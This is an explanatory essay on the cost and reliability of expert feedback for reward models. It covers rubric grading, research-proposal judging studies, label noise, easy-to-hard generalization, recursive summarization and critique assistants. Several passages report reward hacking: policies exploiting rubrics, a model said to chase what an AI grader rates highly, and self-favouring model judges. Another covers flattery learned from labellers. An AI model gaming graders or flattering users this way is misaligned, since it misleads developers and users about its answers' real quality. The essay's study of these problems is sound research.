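Experts can also write a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a good answer, and have a language model grade answers with it. For a question about chest pain, a doctor might give 5 points for telling the person to call an ambulance and 3 for asking when the pain began, and take off 4 for a wrong dose. The model checks each criterion and adds up the points, so an answer that only tells the person to call an ambulance gets 5 of the 8 possible points.

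A rubric saves money because an expert writes it once and a model can then use it to grade every answer. Suppose training produces 800 answers to one question. If an expert spent an hour judging each one at $100 an hour, the total would be $80,000. If the expert instead spent one hour writing a rubric, and a model checked each answer against it for $0.05, the total would be $140.

The largest early example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 as a test of chatbots' answers about health. For 5,000 conversations, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 different criteria, or nearly ten per conversation. Later that year, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues used rubric scores as a training reward in *Rubrics as Rewards*. On medical questions, this worked better than having the judge give each answer one overall rating.

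General lessons from expert feedback can also be reused across tasks. Graders in the GDPval experiments explained each choice in writing, and GPT-5 turned out to lose mainly because of formatting errors. The researchers used one set of instructions to have it convert its documents to images and check them before submitting them. This raised its win rate by about 5 percentage points without further training.

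A rubric is still an imperfect reward that a policy can learn to exploit. In the chest-pain example, a reply could collect points by mentioning everything a doctor might have listed, but be too long for a frightened person to use. The score won't reflect the excess length unless the doctor thought to include a criterion against it. The model that checks the reply can also be fooled. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes the same objection to process reward models, which are learned judges and so bring back the weakness that automatic checks had removed. It proposes having a program check the steps wherever possible, but a program can't check whether medical advice is clear.

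There are few public measurements of how much this happens in leading models. In November 2026, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems "very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly", which may not be what the user wants (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). This is an impression from using the model, and it doesn't show that rubrics are the cause.

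### Judging research proposals

Even experts may not know what to look for in a research proposal, whereas a physician can usually say what a good answer to a patient contains. The research may also take months or years to produce a result. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research the way experienced researchers do.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three proposals for each of 45 prompts, 135 in total. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers on every prompt. For every five prompts, each researcher spent 90 minutes scoring alone and 60 minutes discussing disagreements with a partner, then revised their scores. This took 90 hours of researchers' time.

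At first, two researchers ranking the same pair of proposals agreed 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, counting only judgments in which the researcher reported strong confidence. Requiring a gap of at least two points between the scores raised it to 83%, but left only 18 of 58 pairs.

Baig and colleagues got more pairs from the same work by also comparing proposals written for different prompts. Their final test has 92 pairs, each of which took nearly an hour of researchers' time. They estimate that other researchers agree with the test's labels 77% of the time.

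The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time when it reasoned at length and 48% when it reasoned briefly. None of the other models did clearly better than guessing, and the lowest scored about 41%.

With 92 pairs, a model that guesses would usually score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5's result is only just distinguishable from luck. Small differences between models mean very little. The pairs also share proposals, which widens the range. An 80% chance of telling a judge with 60% accuracy from one who guesses would require about 190 independent pairs. At an hour per pair, experts would have to spend another 100 hours just to measure accuracy properly.

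Readers of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong raised two other objections. One reader calculated that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, and thought neither they nor the models had enough time or information to form a considered opinion. Another pointed out that the researchers could discuss their judgments while the models could not. The research team conceded that it would be more precise to say the models did worse than pairs of researchers did after a discussion.

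Models do much better when experimental results decide the score. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave them eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempts with less computing for experiments, by an estimated factor of 2.3 (range 1.15 to 4.37), and a run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

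The two tests measure different skills. Sherburn's provides the problem, whereas writing a research proposal also requires choosing a problem worth solving. But the results suggest that a model can be good at research while predicting researchers' opinions badly. They also show that running an experiment, instead of asking someone how it would turn out, can save expert time, but only when the experiment is affordable and its result can be measured.

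### What 77% agreement means for the number of labels

The 77% is not the highest score a model could reach, because the test's own labels contain mistakes too. Suppose the labels are wrong with probability e₁ and the other researchers with probability e₂, independently of each other. Their agreement A then satisfies

2A − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂).

For A = 0.77, the left-hand side is 0.54. If the labels and the other researchers are equally reliable, each is wrong 13% of the time, and a perfect judge would match the labels on 87% of pairs. If the labels are always right, the other researchers are wrong 23% of the time, and a perfect judge would score 100%. A perfect judge's score is probably between 87% and 100%, since the test's labels passed stricter filters than the judgments used to check them.

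These error rates also determine how many labels a reward model would need. A researcher who is wrong 13% of the time provides at most 0.44 bits per judgment, and one who is wrong 23% of the time at most 0.22. A developer would need between 2,300 and 4,500 such labels to get as much information as from 1,000 perfect ones. At $100 per label, that raises the cost from $100,000 to between $230,000 and $450,000.

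Those are the clear cases. The unfiltered judgments, made before discussion, agreed 53% of the time, which corresponds to an error rate of about 38%. At that rate, it would take about 23 labels to replace one perfect label. The true number of labels could be far higher, because 53% is so close to chance.

The estimate is also rough. It rests on 85 pairs, and the second opinion on a pair could combine one researcher's score for the first proposal with a different researcher's score for the second, rather than come from one person. When Baig and colleagues counted only pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%, but there were just 50 such pairs.

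More labels would help with some of these disagreements but not others. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and sorted the disagreements by cause:

| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, for example about whether a technique will work | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know of earlier work | 9% |
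| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the prompt | 5% |
| Other reasons | 19% |

Misreadings are ordinary noise, which a second reader or a discussion can remove. But 44% of the disagreements come from different expectations and priorities. Asking more researchers would show how common each view is, but not which expectation is correct or what a developer should value.

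### When the judges are wrong in the same direction

How much a larger budget improves a set of labels depends on whether the problem is cost, noise or an error the judges share. If judgments are expensive but reliable, each one the developer can afford helps. If they are noisy, the developer has to buy several times as many. If the judges share an error, buying more judgments doesn't correct it and makes the wrong answer look more certain.

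The *TASTE* experiments measured an error that model judges shared. The human researchers and the models received the same instructions, which included not focusing on how well a proposal answered its prompt. Yet 42% of the models' explanations relied on fit to the prompt when both proposals in a pair were written for the same prompt, compared with 5% when the prompts differed. When Baig and colleagues removed the prompt, the models' accuracy on the 18 same-prompt pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

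Fable 5 scored 60% on all 92 pairs but 69% on the 74 pairs from different prompts. Together these figures imply that it got only about 23% of the same-prompt pairs right. With 18 pairs this is a rough figure, but it is well below the 50% that guessing would give. The table shows what would happen if a developer took a majority vote among independent judges with different accuracies:

| Judges | Each right 77% of the time | Each guessing | Each right 23% of the time |
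|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 50% | 23% |
| 3 | 87% | 50% | 13% |
| 5 | 92% | 50% | 8% |
| 9 | 97% | 50% | 3% |

Nine good judges are almost always right together, but nine judges who share a bias would agree with one another just as often and almost always be wrong. High agreement therefore doesn't rule out a shared bias.

OpenAI found another shared error when it used GPT-5 to build an automatic grader for professional work. The grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, 5 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. But it agreed with them less often on work by OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that models tend to favour their own answers. If OpenAI trained a model on this grader's judgments, it could reinforce any biases the two share, no matter how many judgments it used.

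People also share biases. Lambert lists preferences for long answers, certain kinds of formatting, flattery and answers that open well, and warns that these easily pass into the trained model. Flattery is harder to detect and correct than length or formatting, partly because developers rarely think to mention it in their instructions to labellers.

Finding an error that a group of judges shares requires evidence from outside the group. In *TASTE*, the researchers' labels exposed the models' bias towards the prompt. But the test scores a judgment as correct when it agrees with the researchers, so it can't reveal a bias the researchers share.

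## Whether feedback on easy tasks carries over to hard ones

A developer who cannot afford thousands of expert judgments can ask people to judge easier cases and rely on the reward model to generalize to the hard ones. Alternatively, experts can judge the hard cases with an AI system's help, to make their judgments faster or more accurate. Researchers have tested both approaches, though mostly on tasks where they already knew the answers.

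### Easy questions as training data

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measured how well language models answer hard questions after seeing only easy ones. If U is a model's accuracy on hard questions with no examples, E its accuracy after easy examples and H its accuracy after hard ones, the share of the gap that easy data closes is

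(E − U) / (H − U).

A model that scores 50% with no examples, 58% after easy ones and 60% after hard ones has closed 80% of the gap.

The questions came from four public datasets and ranged from third-grade science to college physics. Hase and colleagues sorted them by human measures of difficulty, such as grade level or the number of reasoning steps. The main model, Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, was either given eight or ten examples in its prompt or trained on 160. Easy data usually closed 70% to 100% of the gap. The researchers think the model already had the knowledge from pretraining, and a few examples of any difficulty were enough to bring it out. Easy data closed less of the gap when it was far easier than the test questions. On college questions, the share was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade ones.

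They also compared equal budgets, assuming that a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one. More often than not, spending the money on easy labels gave better accuracy on hard questions. Expert judgments can cost a hundred times as much as ordinary ones, so the saving could be far larger on tasks that need experts, if models generalize equally well to those tasks. But the models in this experiment answered questions rather than scoring other models' answers, so it is only indirect evidence about reward models.

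### Reward models that score harder problems

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested reward models directly in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, using competition mathematics problems graded from level 1 to 5. They trained the policy and the reward model on levels 1 to 3, then used the reward model to score solutions at every level. They reasoned that checking a solution is easier than finding one, and that the steps in a hard solution may look much like those in easy ones.

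One use of the reward model was weighted voting. The policy writes many solutions, and the system adds up the scores of those that reach the same final answer, then picks the answer with the highest total. If three solutions with scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2 reach the answer 12, and two with scores of 0.8 and 0.7 reach 15, the system picks 15, whereas a majority vote would pick 12. Weighted voting consistently beat majority voting, and by more on the hard problems. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) puts the gain on harder problems at 8–10%.

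Training a policy against the reward model was less successful. The table shows the percentages of level 1–3 and level 4–5 problems that a model with 7 billion weights solved. The human step labels came from PRM800K, and software produced the automatic ones.

| Training | Human step labels, easy / hard | Automatic step labels, easy / hard |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating solutions to easy problems | 28.2 / 12.2 | 44.1 / 14.9 |
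| Then PPO on easy problems, using known answers | 42.0 / 14.1 | 50.8 / 15.3 |
| Or DPO on easy problems, with the reward model | 42.0 / 12.2 | 53.8 / 16.0 |
| Or PPO on all problems, with the reward model | 45.4 / 14.9 | 53.8 / 16.0 |
| Or DPO on all problems, with the reward model | – | 49.6 / 10.7 |

Sun and colleagues emphasise that the best overall score, 34.0%, beat the previous best from reinforcement learning on all levels, 33.0%, but most of the improvement was on easy problems. On the test's roughly 262 hard problems, the rise from 14.9% to 16.0% is three more problems solved. With the human labels, adding hard problems and the reward model led to about two more hard problems solved than PPO on easy problems alone. In the last row, training on the reward model's scores for hard problems made the policy clearly worse at them.

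The paper does not report a share of the gap closed, because models trained only on easy problems sometimes did better than those trained on all levels. For example, a model that imitated solutions from all five levels solved only 13.7% of the hard problems. In a smaller programming test, a reward model trained on introductory exercises picked the best of 16 programs, which raised the share of interview-level problems solved from 6.0% to 10.7% for the larger of two models.

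### Results since 2025

Later results are less encouraging. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, ranked the questions in six datasets by how well thousands of language models had answered them. They split each dataset into ten groups by difficulty, fine-tuned models with 1 to 14 billion weights on one group at a time, and tested them on the other nine. Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty. When the difference was large, some models did worse than before training.

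Kordi and colleagues conclude that earlier papers may have overestimated generalization, but the two measures can disagree without either being wrong. If training on hard examples raises accuracy by one point and training on easy ones raises it by 0.8, easy data closes 80% of the gap between the untrained model and the one trained on hard examples, yet it barely improves accuracy. Some of the training groups were also small, with only 117 questions each in one dataset.

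They also found that the questions models get wrong are often not the ones people consider hard. Difficulty for people matters for a feedback budget because it determines how much each judgment costs. But questions that are hard for people can include many that are easy for a model, so Hase and colleagues may have succeeded partly because the jump in difficulty was smaller for the model than the grade levels suggest.

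A problem's format may matter more than its difficulty. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that training on small planning problems generally helped with larger ones in the same format, but the benefit was almost zero or even negative when the format changed. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), where a stronger model supervised a weaker one's answers, training on only very easy or only very hard mathematics generally gave worse results than training on a varied mixture. This suggests collecting at least some feedback on hard problems.

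None of these three experiments trained a reward model on human judgments. The 2025 survey does cover reward models, and cites tests in which performance dropped by an average of 24.9% and 11.8% on two sets of problems from the AIME, a harder competition. It describes the generalization of existing reward models as very limited.

### Judging a book without reading it

Recursive reward modeling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, is one way to reduce the time people spend on hard judgments. Suppose a developer wants to train an agent to write fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every judgment would be far too slow, so other agents help the person by summarising the plot, checking the grammar and describing how the characters develop. People can train each of these assistants with ordinary comparisons, since a plot summary is much easier to judge than a novel. Once the novel-writing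 agent is good enough, it could help people evaluate something harder.

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, put a version of this into practice at OpenAI. Their labellers needed over 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to write a summary, so they split the task up:

1. Software cut each book into about 200 passages, and a version of GPT-3 summarised each one.
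2. The software joined 10 to 13 of these summaries, and the model summarised the result.
3. This continued, usually for two more levels, until one summary covered the whole book.

At each level, people wrote summaries or compared two written by the model. They judged a summary only against the text it summarised, which was either a passage of the book or a set of shorter summaries, so a person judging the summary of a whole book read a few pages instead of several hundred. One such task took less than a fiftieth of the time needed to read and summarise a book.

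The researchers collected about 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons. They then tested their models on 40 popular books from 2020, which the models had not seen. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the models' summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15% scored 5, but its average score was far below that of the human summaries. Many of the models' summaries read like lists of events, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* did not mention his presidency.

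Wu and colleagues found that feedback on a small part of the book-summarization task carried over well to whole books. A model trained only on the first 10 to 13 passages of each book, plus one summary combining them, did about as well on whole books as models trained at every level of summary. Comparisons also became more useful than demonstrations as the data grew. On single passages, training on 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons worked clearly better than training on 20,000 demonstrations, and a comparison took about a third as long to collect as a demonstration.

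### Critiques that help and critiques that mislead

An assistant can also point out flaws in an answer. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), labellers found more flaws, including more serious ones, when they could see a model's critiques. They didn't save any time, and if anything took slightly longer because they had more to write down.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to review code. Contractors hid a subtle bug in a program and described it, then ranked several critiques of that program. Because they knew where the bug was, they could easily tell which critiques had caught it. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse, probably because the contractors agreed less often about which critiques were good.

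A contractor working alone took about fifty minutes to review one program. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique wrote more thorough reviews than those working alone, but they also reported more problems that were trivial or imaginary, though fewer than CriticGPT did by itself.

CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. When it flagged a problem, a second rater who saw the critique said the answer deserved a substantially lower rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second rater marked down only 6% of such answers. At those rates, finding one badly flawed answer takes about four reviews instead of about 17. Part of the difference comes from selection, since the 24% covers only answers CriticGPT had flagged.

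*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, measured how misleading help affects people's accuracy. People checked whether sentences written by Gemini were true, with different kinds of help from an AI fact-checker. On the 280 sentences about which the fact-checker was least sure, people without help were right 69.3% of the time. Seeing the fact-checker's search results and quotations, but not its conclusions, raised accuracy to 73.3%. When people also saw its reasoning and verdicts, accuracy rose to 86% on sentences where the fact-checker was right but fell significantly below the unaided level where it was wrong, with no significant gain overall.

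In a later round, when the raters had more experience, quotations no longer made a measurable difference. Showing the fact-checker's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made the raters less accurate.

Choosing which sentences people needed to check saved more work than helping them check. The fact-checker alone was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, and a majority vote of human raters was right on 80.6%. Using human votes only for the 280 uncertain sentences raised accuracy to 89.3%, with about 85% less human work than checking everything. When raters saw quotations, accuracy was 91.3%, although some of them had already practised in earlier rounds. Jain and colleagues chose the uncertainty cutoff using the same sentences they tested on, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences.

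### When help pays for itself

Training an assistant takes feedback too. Suppose a developer needs N hard judgments, each costing c without help and h with it, and the feedback to train the assistant costs A. The total falls only if

A + N·h < N·c, or N > A / (c − h).

If help cuts the cost of a judgment from $100 to $50 and training the assistant takes $50,000 of feedback, the developer breaks even at 1,000 judgments:

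| Hard judgments | Cost without help | Cost with help |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | $50,000 | $75,000 |
| 1,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 5,000 | $500,000 | $300,000 |

This assumes that the judgments are equally reliable. If misleading critiques raise the error rate from 17% to 25%, the information in each judgment falls from 0.34 bits to 0.19, and the cost per bit falls only from about $292 to $265. The extra errors therefore cancel most of the saving, even without counting the cost of the assistant.

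Help can also be useful when it doesn't save time. By the same formula, the rise in accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3% in the fact-checking experiment increases the information in each judgment by almost half, so a developer would need about a third fewer judgments. The formula assumes that raters' errors are independent, which is doubtful when they all see the same quotations.

An assistant that helps people review answers is most likely to reduce the total feedback needed if training it takes little feedback and the developer can use it for many tasks. CriticGPT had some of these advantages. It started from the same model as ChatGPT, and its reward model reused comparisons collected for ChatGPT. Although it was trained on critiques of code, it also found flaws in answers to other tasks, most of which contained no code. But McAleese and colleagues did not train a new policy on the improved reviews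 because they considered it too expensive, so nobody knows whether CriticGPT saved feedback overall.

For the books, the fiftyfold saving applies to each judgment, not the whole project. The 100,000 labels took as much time as reading and summarising up to 2,000 books. Someone who has spent 12 hours reading a book can also judge more than one summary of it. Twenty comparisons at five minutes each would average about 41 minutes including the reading, although all twenty would concern the same book. Wu and colleagues did not test training on whole books, but they think it would probably have failed anyway, partly because the model would have had to connect each judgment to a very long text.

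### Errors that build up or go unnoticed

An assistant's mistakes can become part of the next system's training signal. Leike and colleagues asked whether these errors would grow from one level to the next, and in the book experiment they did. Summaries of whole books got clearly lower ratings than those at any single step, because the final summary contained the mistakes from every level. The labels were also worse, since people agreed less often when the summaries they had to judge from were incoherent.

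Labellers could not see some of these mistakes. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand, and the model took this as a proposal of marriage when it was an invitation to dance. A labeller who saw only the summaries at the next level would have had no reason to object. Splitting up the task can also lose a theme that builds through many small details, none of them important enough for a chapter summary.

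Leike and colleagues hoped that training could correct errors at each level, for example by using several agents or having agents look for one another's mistakes. Some evidence supports this. More training on single passages generally improved the summaries one level up, and contractors removed many of CriticGPT's false alarms. Dividing a task also leaves a record, so a person who doubts a claim in a book summary can trace it to the original passage. In the 2021 experiment, however, labellers checked each summary only against the text one level below, because letting them consult the book would have complicated the task.

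Failures of generalization are harder to notice without labels for hard tasks. Sun and colleagues had the answers to their hard problems, so they could see that one form of training had lowered accuracy on them from 14.9% to 10.7%. They also used accuracy on 500 other problems, from all five difficulty levels, to decide which version of each policy to keep. A developer without those labels could do neither, and might keep training while the reward model's scores kept rising.

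A small set of expert judgments can be used to check the reward model instead of training it. If the reward model is badly wrong on 5% of the policy's answers, a random sample of 60 answers has a 95% chance of including at least one of these errors. At $100 per judgment, the sample costs $6,000. The check has to be repeated during training because the sample must come from the current policy. It can also take a long time if the experts must judge without help. Wu and colleagues needed 80 full readings, or more than 960 hours, to test their book summaries.
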